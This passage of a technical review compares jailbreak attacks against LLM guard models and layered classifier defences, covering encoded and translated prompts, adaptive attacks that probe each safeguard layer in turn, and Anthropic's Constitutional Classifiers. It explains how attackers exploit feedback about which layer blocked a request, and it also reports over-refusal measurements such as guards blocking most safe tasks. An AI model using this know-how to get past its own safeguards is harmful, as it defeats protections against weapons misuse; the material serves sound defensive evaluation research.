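For Llama-2, s + p − 1 is 0.17 + 0.57 − 1, which is negative, so j lies between 0% and 17%. For Mistral, j lies between 0.98 + 0.37 − 1 = 35% and 37%. Llama-2's highest possible value is less than half of Mistral's lowest, so the two models rank in the same order with the filter as without it. The apparent reversal comes entirely from counting refusals as passes.

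The limits also bear on a claim by Xin and colleagues about the two Llama models. They observe that these models are harder to jailbreak but have higher pass rates, and infer that the jailbreaks that do work on them tend to be stealthier. Testing this requires the evasion rate, j divided by s. For AutoDAN, it is between 36% and 38% on Mistral but could be anything from 0% to 100% on Llama-2. The claim may be right, but the higher pass rate would appear even if the filter caught every successful attack on Llama-2.

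Applied to the six attacks on Mistral, the same calculation gives the following ranges for the share of attempts that are both harmful and unblocked:

| Attack on Mistral | Bare success | With OpenAI's filter | With LlamaGuard | With GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 98% | 35–37% | 11–13% | 22–24% |
| Adaptive | 99% | 0% | 0% | 21–22% |
| PAIR | 94% | 12–18% | 3–9% | 2–8% |
| TAP | 98% | 26–28% | 6–8% | 9–11% |
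| DrAttack | 67% | 0–29% | 0–26% | 58–67% |
| CodeChameleon | 42% | 6–42% | 0–20% | 42% |

The ranges are narrow for attacks that almost always succeed against the bare model, because nearly every pass is then harmful. They are wide for DrAttack and CodeChameleon, but some changes in ranking are still certain. With OpenAI's filter, CodeChameleon does better than "Adaptive", although it succeeds less than half as often against the bare model. With GradSafe, DrAttack and CodeChameleon become the two most successful attacks, ahead of four that do much better against the bare model.

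No comparable conclusion is certain for LlamaGuard. Either of the disguised attacks could be the most effective against it or could fail completely. Xin and colleagues break down detection on Mistral by whether the attack succeeded, which is the right way to resolve this. The same breakdown would have been most informative on the Llama models, where most attempts ended in refusal.

### Encoded and translated prompts

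Testing a guard model without a language model behind it makes it easier to isolate how disguising a prompt affects detection. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) rewrote 1,879 unsafe prompts with each of ten single-turn jailbreak methods, producing 18,790 jailbreak prompts. They compared the share of prompts each guard flagged before and after the rewriting. LlamaGuard's detection rate fell from 81.64% to 57.48%, and that of OpenAI's moderation API fell from 76.64% to 39.19%.

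Almost all of LlamaGuard's decline came from three of the ten methods. It flagged 2.55% of the prompts in Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), 4.84% of those in a simple letter-shifting cipher, and 32.73% of those in Zulu. Each method contributed the same number of prompts, so LlamaGuard must have flagged about 76% of the prompts from the other seven, which included role-play, fiction and code framings. That is only five or six points below its rate for plain prompts.

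Yang and colleagues tested the guards on prompts alone and sent nothing to a target model, so these are not evasion rates. The gap in LlamaGuard may have made little difference with models like those in the MLCommons benchmark, which seldom gave harmful answers to encoded requests.

Yang and colleagues improved LlamaGuard's detection in two ways. They put a program in front of it that detects the three disguises and turns the text back into English, which raised detection across the ten methods from 57.65% to 76.23% in a separate comparison. They also trained a small add-on to LlamaGuard on 940 of the jailbreak prompts, which alone raised detection to 92.31%. Both changes together raised it to 94.05%. However, the training and test prompts came from the same ten methods, so the result shows how well a guard can learn attacks that its developer already knows. Similarly, the decoding program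 helps only with encodings it was built to handle.

False alarms were rare in this test. Yang and colleagues combine the detection rate and the false-alarm rate into one score, the square root of detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate). LlamaGuard's score of 75.88% and detection rate of 57.65% imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, compared with 6% in the study by Xin and colleagues. The harmless prompts here were 2,000 everyday instructions unrelated to dangerous topics. In the invented service with 100,000 prompts, the lower rate would mean roughly 100 false alarms instead of 6,000.

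### Newly written prompts

Another weakness of public test prompts is that a guard's developer may have trained on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The new prompts mostly give harmful requests a plausible setting, such as academic research or a company's security review. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but reached only 33.8% on the new ones. Young reports that every model was less accurate on the new prompts, with drops ranging from 6.5 points for one of IBM's Granite Guardian models to 57.2 points for Qwen3Guard-8B.

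Accuracy exaggerates some of these drops because harmless prompts make up more of the public set (about 500 of 1,300) than of the new one (10 of 145). A guard that rarely flags anything gets most of the harmless prompts right, which raises its accuracy on the public set regardless of how well it detects attacks.

A fairer comparison uses only the harmful prompts. Young gives each guard's accuracy on all 935 harmful prompts and on the 145 new prompts, 10 of which are harmless. He doesn't say how many of those 10 each guard got right, but because there are so few, the detection rates can still be calculated to within narrow ranges.

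| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts detected, public (derived) | Harmful prompts detected, new (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

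The three guards that did best on public prompts each lost at least 30 points on the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the harmless prompts in the public set. It detected about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its detection of harmful prompts fell little or not at all. The smaller Granite model, which Young singles out for how well it generalises, did about equally well on both sets, but it caught only half of the harmful prompts in either and wrongly refused about a quarter of the harmless ones.

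(The derived figures assume 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. Young's list of sources adds up to 100 more harmless prompts than that, but his overall accuracies fit the smaller number.)

Young suspects that public prompts had leaked into the training data of the guards with the largest drops, but he acknowledges that his data cannot prove it. The new prompts may also be harder. One of his printed examples asks what protects an organisation against social engineering, a question that a guard would usually be right to allow. Two annotators can agree that such a prompt belongs to an attack, but a guard that sees only the prompt cannot know this. Across all the models, guards misjudged 96.8% of business framings, the hardest category, but that category has only 28 prompts. Because the study has only 145 new prompts, all by the same author, it is better evidence of a large drop for the leading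 guards than of any ranking among them.

LlamaGuard's low score of 21% is also hard to reconcile with the other studies. Xin and colleagues, who link to the same release, found that it flagged 96% of plain harmful prompts, and Yang and colleagues, who also used it, found 82%. Young's public set consists mostly of jailbreak texts collected online. LlamaGuard is meant to recognise harmful content, and a jailbreak template that contains no harmful request may not violate any of its categories. If the collections include many such templates, the low score reflects the choice of test prompts more than LlamaGuard's ability to stop harmful requests.

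Young also found a failure that detection rates don't measure. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard and the smaller Granite model answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, respectively. Young treats this as a new way to obtain harmful content. In most products, though, the user never sees what the guard writes, so the consequence depends on what the surrounding software does when it receives no verdict. The failure is a missed attack if the software lets the request through, and a possible false alarm if it blocks the request.

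The instructions that accompany the prompt also affect a guard's accuracy. Young gave five of the guards the same 1,445 prompts in seven templates. Accuracy varied by one point for Qwen3Guard and by 20.7 points for Google's ShieldGemma-2B. Two studies of the same guard may therefore disagree only because they used different templates.

### Where the guard sits and what it sees

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested guards on a simulated household robot controlled by a language model, using 300 unsafe instructions under five jailbreak attacks and 300 safe tasks. A chatbot guard can check the prompt or the answer, but here a guard could check the user's instruction, the model's plan, or each action just before the robot carried it out.

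Wang and colleagues avoid the problem with the pass rate by reporting two measures. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe attempts in which the guard never intervened, and the hazard success rate is the share in which the harm actually happened in the simulator. With no guard, 47.7% of the attacks ended in harm. These are the averages over the five attacks with GPT-4o as the controlling model:

| Guard | What it checks | Bypass rate | Harm carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
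|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Instruction | 40.0% | 20.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Instruction and camera image | 54.5% | 28.6% | 1.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Plan | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Plan and camera image | 66.1% | 34.1% | 11.7% |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% |

RoboSafe's result is similar to PromptGuard's in a different setting. It had by far the lowest bypass rate, but it also blocked 91% of the safe tasks. The robot completed 11.3% of its safe tasks with RoboSafe and 64.8% with no guard.

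Llama Guard's bypass rates varied by attack, which its averages don't show. One attack rewrites the dangerous instruction in innocent words. The instruction check missed 67% of those attempts, and the plan check missed 48%. Another attack leaves the instruction as it is and adds a demand that the robot list its actions regardless. The instruction check missed 24% of those, while the plan check missed 46%. Across all five attacks, the bypass rate ranged from 15% to 67% for the instruction check but only from 41% to 48% for the plan check. The wording of the attack varies much more than the actions needed to start a fire, so a guard that reads the plan is less sensitive to the attack family. CodeChameleon showed the same advantage for output screening. But Llama Guard's plan check was worse overall than its instruction check, because it missed slightly more attacks on average and blocked eight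 times as many safe tasks.

Giving the guard the robot's camera image made it miss more attacks, which surprised Wang and colleagues. They suggest that an image full of ordinary household objects dilutes the warning signs in the text. But the image also lowered the false-positive rate, from 21.7% to 11.7% for the check on the plan, so the guard may simply have flagged fewer inputs overall, as it would with a higher threshold. Comparing the two versions at the same false-positive rate would show whether the image makes the guard worse at telling safe from unsafe.

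The bypass rate and the hazard success rate are not always consistent. RoboGuard, which checks plans and asks the model for a new one when it finds a violation, had a bypass rate of 82% and a hazard success rate of 23.9%. If it intervened in only 18% of attempts, it could have prevented harm in at most 18%, which would leave a hazard success rate of about 30%. Wang and colleagues attribute the low rate of harm to the new plans. This discrepancy suggests that they counted at least some attempts with a revised plan as bypasses, in which case RoboGuard's bypass rate is not comparable with those of guards that simply stop the robot.

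Wang and colleagues ran each guard in one position at a time. The check on the instruction and the check on the plan did best against different attacks, so a robot with both might be noticeably safer than a robot with only one. It would also block more safe tasks than either check alone, especially if the two checks rarely flag the same ones.

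## An open-source pipeline tested with fixed and adaptive attacks

Xin and colleagues' attacks took no account of the filters, so their results leave open how well a layered defence holds up when the attacker targets the filters too. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), from FAR.AI and UK AISI, built a pipeline from open-weight models and attacked it first with published jailbreaks and then with an attack designed for layered defences. The paper appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026.

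### The pipeline

The pipeline uses Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with step-by-step reasoning switched off. An input classifier and an output classifier each give a score between 0 and 1, and the pipeline rejects the request if either score reaches its threshold. McKenzie and colleagues avoided an exchange classifier because text that fooled the input classifier might fool it too.

They compared six classifiers, using the same one in both positions. Four were trained as guard models: Google's ShieldGemma, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4, and WildGuard. The other two, Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B, are ordinary chat models made into classifiers with a prompt alone. The prompt asks whether a text requests or provides information that would help someone cause harm, and includes two worked examples (hence "few-shot-prompted"). The score is the probability the model gives to "yes" rather than "no".

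McKenzie and colleagues chose thresholds at which every pipeline refused about 15% of 4,000 harmless queries, with the two classifiers contributing about equally. They did this to avoid favouring classifiers that, like PromptGuard, flagged everything. In a worked example with Gemma 2, the thresholds were about 5% for prompts and 1% for answers, so even a low estimated probability of harm triggered a flag.

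McKenzie and colleagues call a 15% refusal rate impractically high for most applications. The rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, because the harmless queries include some that models often refuse by mistake. A real product would still need higher classifier thresholds, and the classifiers would then miss at least as many attacks as they did here, probably more.

### Two sets of requests and three fixed attacks

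The researchers used two sets of harmful requests. StrongREJECT has 313, on topics such as illegal goods, violence and disinformation. ClearHarm has 179, on biological, chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons and malicious code. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues explain in *ClearHarm* (2025) that many older test requests have a harmless near-equivalent. For example, one StrongREJECT request asks for a bot that automates hate speech. Without the word "hate", it is an ordinary programming question whose answer still helps the attacker. A rephrasing attack can therefore succeed with a question that no filter should block. For ClearHarm, Hollinsworth and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write requests that are useful only for causing harm.

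Best-of-N, the first of the three fixed attacks, makes random changes to the text, such as scrambled words and odd capitals, and tries 1,000 versions of each request. ReNeLLM, one of the disguising attacks that Xin and colleagues ran, gets 200 tries. PAP rephrases the request using persuasion techniques, such as citing an authority, and gets 40 tries. A request counts as broken if any try works.

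The grading is stricter than in *HarmBench*. An attack succeeds only if GPT-4o judges that the model did not refuse and gives the answer full marks for being both convincing and specific, so an answer that complies but is vague counts as a failed attack.

| Requests | Attack | No classifier | Gemma 2, prompted | Qwen3, prompted | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
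| StrongREJECT | PAP | 65% | 12% | 33% | 24% | 47% | 57% | 41% |
| StrongREJECT | ReNeLLM | 76% | 0% | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| StrongREJECT | Best-of-N | 25% | 0% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ClearHarm | PAP | 99% | 0% | 1% | 13% | 77% | 84% | 64% |
| ClearHarm | ReNeLLM | 100% | 0% | 9% | 1% | 42% | 28% | 100% |
| ClearHarm | Best-of-N | 62% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% | 4% |

Prompted Gemma 2 beat ShieldGemma in all six rows, although Google made ShieldGemma by training the same Gemma 2 model further. The wording of the prompt may account for some of the lead, because it tells the classifier to ignore any context or intent that the user describes, which is what PAP supplies. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the remaining 12% for PAP on StrongREJECT to requests that can be read as harmless.

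With WildGuard in the pipeline, ReNeLLM succeeded on 4% of StrongREJECT requests but on every request in ClearHarm, the more dangerous set. WildGuard therefore made no difference on ClearHarm, which shows the risk of relying on one set of requests. Llama Guard 3 and 4 also let through more on ClearHarm under every attack. ClearHarm was harder for attackers only in the pipelines with the two prompted classifiers or ShieldGemma, although Hollinsworth and colleagues present it as the harder set. With no classifier, all three attacks did better on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT. A plausible explanation is that a good classifier easily recognises a blunt request for a weapon, while a jailbroken model answers it anyway.

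### Why 0% was not an estimate of robustness

An attack that targeted each layer of the Gemma 2 pipeline in turn got harmful answers to 71% of the ClearHarm requests. A version developed on a different pipeline and then used on this one got harmful answers to 33%.

The three fixed attacks together made 1,240 tries at each of the 179 requests, about 222,000 in all, and none worked, so the earlier 0% was not bad luck in a small sample. If the requests were a random sample of their kind, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 1.7% for new requests under the same three attacks. The limit doesn't cover other attacks, because the three weren't a random sample of the methods an attacker might use. They were published methods, written without this pipeline in mind.

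Any measured success rate is a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve, so fixed attacks are much more informative when they succeed than when they fail. WildGuard's 100% means that an attack anyone can copy already breaks it. Gemma 2's 0% shows only that its classifiers recognise three known attacks, which helps against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet. Rankings that use fixed attacks to compare commercial systems have the same limit.

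Testing the bare model would not have revealed the problem either. PAP succeeded on 99% of the ClearHarm requests against Qwen3-14B with no classifiers, and the adaptive attack did worse. Against the whole pipeline, PAP succeeded on none of them.

Other defences show similar gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For two of the defences, success rates were as low as 1% under a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% under adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tuned the attack to each defence, so their results show that these defences can be broken,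 but not how much effort that takes or which defence is best.

Some comparisons exaggerate the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low attack success rates under fixed attacks had rates of up to 50% under adaptive ones. The fixed rates come from 420 cases and the adaptive rates from a "vulnerable subset" of 40. If the subset contains the cases that were easiest to attack, part of the difference comes from the choice of cases.

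Measured robustness to adaptive attacks also depends on which attack is used. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a guard model around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, with two adaptive attacks. The first succeeded 3% of the time with the guard and 74% without it. The second was weaker overall and used about a thirtieth of the search budget, but it got past the guard 19% of the time.

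The 71% has the same limitation, since it shows only what one team achieved with one method. McKenzie and colleagues ran four finished versions of the attack, which varied considerably in success, and report the best. That is the right result to report for a worst case, because an attacker would also keep whichever version worked. For a similar reason, they think time-limited human red-teaming, which Anthropic used to test Claude's classifiers, could badly overestimate security.

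### Why layers that can be probed separately do not multiply

Layers that tend to miss the same attacks let through more than the product of their miss rates, as in the earlier example of Model A. For two layers that judge the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula:

share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. When ρ is zero, the formula reduces to p₁p₂.

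Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how far real layers depart from independence, using 560 dangerous actions that a gate should stop an AI agent from taking. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, they would together have missed 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. A judge paired with a filter made of fixed text rules missed 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%, although developers had tuned the rules on some of the same actions. The pipeline from FAR.AI and UK AISI uses the same language model for both classifiers, so it probably resembles the pair of judges more, even though its classifiers read different texts.

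Yang's tests included no adaptive attacker. Such an attacker can succeed in far fewer tries than multiplying the layers' miss rates would suggest, even when the layers are fully independent. Suppose there are three such layers, and a random variation of an attack gets past each of them one time in 1,000. An attacker who learns only that a request failed has to get past all three on the same try, which takes about a billion tries on average. An attacker who can see which layer stopped the request, and can keep what already works while changing the rest, needs about 1,000 tries per layer, or about 3,000 in total.

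Real systems fall between these two extremes, because what helps an attack get past one layer may make it harder to get past another. McKenzie and colleagues saw such interference, which is probably one reason the adaptive attack had a success rate of only 71%, compared with 99% for PAP on the unprotected model. The classifiers gave some protection against the adaptive attack, but far less than against the fixed attacks.

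Testing each layer with its own adaptive attack doesn't show whether any single prompt gets past them all, because the attack usually finds a different prompt for each layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked their stack of seven safeguards as a whole. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks got through than the separate measurements had predicted. The stack also wrongly refused 83% of harmless prompts, against a predicted 60%.

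### What the researchers recommend to developers

Their main recommendation is to hide which layer blocked a request. Refusals should look alike whether they come from the model or from a classifier, for example by having the model write the refusal when a classifier flags a request. Response times can also reveal which layer it was, so they suggest running every request through all the stages even after one has flagged it.

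Both measures have drawbacks. Running every stage uses computing power on requests the system has already rejected. Uniform refusals keep honest customers from knowing whether a classifier misfired or the model declined. The stop reason that Anthropic's API returns for a blocked request helps customers find false positives, but it also gives attackers information. When a classifier cuts off an answer midway, attackers can tell that it intervened, whatever the message says.

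Hiding this information may not account for all of the drop from 71% to 33%, because the two attacks differed in other ways. McKenzie and colleagues used 507 GPU-hours to prepare the first attack and 15 for the second. They also chose among versions of the second by trying them on the target's individual classifiers, which an outsider could not do. In principle, an attacker could choose by testing against the whole pipeline instead, but the researchers did not try this.

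They also advise developers to keep production classifiers and closely related models out of open-weight releases and public moderation services. Attacks developed on other models are less likely to transfer to a classifier trained on private data or built from an unpublished model. This advice is awkward for smaller companies, which often rely on guard models such as Llama Guard because anyone can download them. An attacker can also download them and develop attacks without sending the company any requests.

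McKenzie and colleagues add in their summary of the work, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, that developers need to test layered systems with attacks designed to get through several layers.

### Stating the attacker's access and feedback

The first step in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is for developers to say what their safeguards must prevent, and preferably which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about them. A test report needs the same information about the attacker it used. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the target: full access to its internals, access to its outputs with their probabilities, and access to the final output only. For a pipeline, the report should also state whether the attacker could query the layers separately or tell which one had blocked a request. The three tests of the Gemma 2 pipeline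 on ClearHarm differ on most of these points:

| | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack | Attack developed on another pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the target | Whole pipeline, final output only | Whole pipeline, final output only | Whole pipeline, plus its separate classifiers when choosing a version |
| Feedback used in preparation | None | Which layer blocked each request | Full scores from the other pipeline |
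| Tries per request in the final test | 40, 200 or 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Computing to prepare | None against this pipeline | 507 GPU-hours, about $1,000 | 15 GPU-hours, about $30 |
| Harmless queries refused | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Success | 0% | 71% | 33% |

The computing costs leave out the researchers' trial runs with other settings, so an attacker starting from nothing would pay more.

The report should also list any safeguards that the testers were exempt from. McKenzie and colleagues found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their components separately, and the two companies fixed some of these weaknesses. Anthropic had approved the researchers' account for the work on Opus 4, and they write that the account would otherwise have been banned for the volume of harmful requests in their exploratory tests. Their 79% success rate on 100 questions about biological weapons was therefore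 measured with Opus 4's classifiers in place but without the account rules that a real attacker would also have had to get around.

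## Claude with and without Constitutional Classifiers

The classifiers around Claude Opus 4 belong to a line of safeguards Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the second. Because Anthropic controls both the model and the classifiers, its researchers could run the same prompts through the same model with the classifiers on and off.

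Both generations of Constitutional Classifiers guard against universal jailbreaks that get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Sharma and colleagues argue that these jailbreaks matter most because someone without training needs help at many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong. They therefore define a universal jailbreak as one that reliably gets highly detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of queries in a domain.

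### From written rules to training data

A constitution here is a list of plain-language rules for which content to allow and which to block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues print the constitution they used for chemical weapons. The harmful half covers topics such as obtaining, producing and dispersing tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless half includes household products, school laboratory work and the chemistry of cooking. The harmless half also includes making a fake ID and running a phishing scam, because this classifier screens only for chemical weapons and the model's refusal training is meant to handle other crimes.

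Sharma and colleagues turn the rules into training data. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to answer without refusing, writes queries that cover the categories. It then writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any accidental refusals. The researchers vary the texts by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. The changes preserve the meaning, so each new text keeps the label of the original. The researchers also add ordinary harmless queries and answers to reduce false alarms.

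This method lets Anthropic respond to a new weakness by adding a rule and generating more data, without waiting to collect real attacks. Its main limitation, as with the LlamaGuard that Yang and colleagues retrained, is that the researchers can train the classifiers only on disguises they know about.

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without data from the harmless rules, and including the data improved robustness by more than 40%. This is probably because a classifier trained on few innocent chemistry questions gives many of them high scores. The developer then has to raise the threshold to avoid refusing them, which lets more attacks through.

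### How the input and output classifiers work

Both classifiers are language models that Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned for this task. The input classifier reads the prompt inside a template that describes the task and predicts whether the next words will label the prompt harmful. The researchers also trained it to flag any prompt that tries to set up a code with the model, whatever the code is for, because the output classifier reads only the answer and cannot interpret an answer in a private code.

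After each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

The difficulty in training it is that each label applies to a whole answer, while the classifier has to give a score after every token. Sharma and colleagues add up the prediction errors at all positions, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer as early as it can. There are two natural ways to define the prediction at a position. One uses the score at that token, which makes training stable. The other uses the highest score so far, which matches how the system works, because once it has stopped an answer it can't resume it. But with the highest score, only one token in the sequence affects the training, which can make it unstable. The researchers therefore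 shift gradually from the first to the second:

prediction at token t = (1 − ω) × (score at t) + ω × (highest score up to t)

Here ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

### Setting the thresholds

For the affordable version of the system, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within three limits. Compared with the model without classifiers, the system could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most 5 points more prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. It could also flag at most 5% of single-turn WildChat queries.

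They chose the pair using their own set of jailbreak prompts, which appears to overlap with the set they used to report results. An overlap would make the results look too good, though probably only slightly, because they were choosing only two numbers and had thousands of prompts.

### The automated test: 86% against 4.4%

For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues guarded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. They generated attacks targeting ten questions about chemical weapons by combining published jailbreaks, weaknesses they had found themselves, and transformations such as ciphers and translation. Of the 10,000 prompts Anthropic reports, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

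The 86% success rate is high partly because the researchers kept only prompts that got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Refusal training therefore stopped 14% of the attacks that worked on a model without it. The 86% doesn't estimate how often jailbreaks in general succeed against Claude.

The classifiers only block answers, so their evasion rate is 4.4% divided by 86%, or about 5%. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions.

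The grading was fairly strict on the defender. An answer counted as harmful if it covered at least two, and about a quarter, of the points that a helpful-only model typically gave, and a final model judged that it answered the question. But the attacks were fixed, although the researchers had designed some of them to get past classifiers. The 4.4% is therefore only a lower limit, like the 0% for the Gemma 2 pipeline.

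In a separate check of 10,000 jailbreak attempts that took partial answers into account, the system failed to block 3.3% and stopped another 1.17% only after showing text that a model judged harmful. Counting these late stops as failures raises the total to about 4.5%, which does not change the overall picture much.

On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant.

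But the false alarms were concentrated on chemistry:

| Harmless requests | Refused or flagged because of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26% |

Claude alone refused 3.6% of the WildChat chemistry conversations, so the classifiers would nearly double the refusals for people asking about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistaken refusals at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the small ones were not capable enough in advanced chemistry.

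The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from Anthropic's API prices. The average prompt in their sample had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600, so almost all of the extra cost came from the input classifier reading the prompt. (Long prompts include the earlier conversation and any attached documents.)

Sharma and colleagues also compared their classifiers with versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that were only prompted to act as classifiers. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less, although they were built from a smaller model. But McKenzie and colleagues found that a prompted Gemma 2 did better than the guard model Google had trained from it. Whether training beats prompting therefore seems to depend on the training data and how closely they match the harm being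 tested.

### The prototype: thousands of hours of human attacks

Before the automated test, Anthropic ran a bug bounty programme that paid people to find weaknesses in an earlier prototype. The prototype protected the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers built from the same model, and it covered all CBRN weapons. Anthropic set it to block aggressively, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

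Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had to get answers to ten questions with one jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. A model drew up a rubric of key facts from helpful-only answers, and a participant's answer counted if it scored at least half as many points on the rubric as the average helpful-only answer. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could then submit once more.

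Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into short time slots and counted the slots in which each person was active. They chose the slot length to match the hours that 69 participants had reported. This gave 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They note that participants may have overstated their hours.

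None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with half the detail of the helpful-only model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across several reports.

One report initially seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a fault in the software around the classifiers, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues do not count the report against the classifiers, which is reasonable for measuring how well the classifiers recognise harmful text. However, a test of the deployed system should count it, because a real attacker would have received the text.

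The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Participants rephrased a question until it sounded innocent, or got very long answers that scored points by covering a lot of ground. Sharma and colleagues read some of these answers and concluded that many were much less useful than their scores suggested. This supports the view that the classifiers were hard to beat directly. It also makes the scores an unreliable measure of how much harmful help participants got, and the main evidence that they got little is the researchers' own reading of the answers.

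Sharma and colleagues then took a random 10% of the prompts that participants had sent and ran them with different sets of safeguards:

| Safeguards | Prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training alone stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that worked on the helpful-only model. The input classifier blocked most of the rest, and the output classifier then stopped three quarters of the attacks that still got through.

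The bare-model success rate is 14% here and 86% in the automated test, though both tests used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference comes mostly from the prompts. People trying to get past the classifiers often changed the question so much that even a helpful-only model gave nothing harmful, while the automated test included only prompts that worked on such a model. The evasion rates are much closer, at about 4% (0.5% divided by 14%) and 5%.

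### What a partial defence is worth

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to argue that classifiers can help even if they let some answers through. Suppose making a weapon takes N steps, all of which must succeed. With a helpful-only model, the attacker succeeds at each step 95% of the time. With the classifiers, the attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time, which still gives a 95% chance of success, and a partial answer 40% of the time, which gives a 50% chance. The success rate per step is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

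The chance of completing all 50 steps of a process is about 8% (0.95^50) without classifiers and about 0.0002% (0.77^50) with them. Sharma and colleagues simulate this and find a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.

The reduction depends heavily on the number of steps and on the assumption that the attacker gets only one try at each. For ten steps, the classifiers lower the chance of success from 60% to 7%, a factor of only about eight. If the attacker can tell when a step has failed and try once more with the same odds, the chance of completing 50 steps is about 88% without classifiers and 7% with them, a factor of about 13. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could recover from some errors by asking further questions, and they present the model only as an illustration.

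### Two systems, two kinds of test

The paper's abstract reports thousands of hours of red-teaming (attacks by testers on a system's defences) and a 0.38-point rise in refusals. These results come from different systems:

| | Prototype | Affordable version |
|---|---|---|
| Model guarded | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 |
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
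| Weapons covered | All CBRN | Chemical only |
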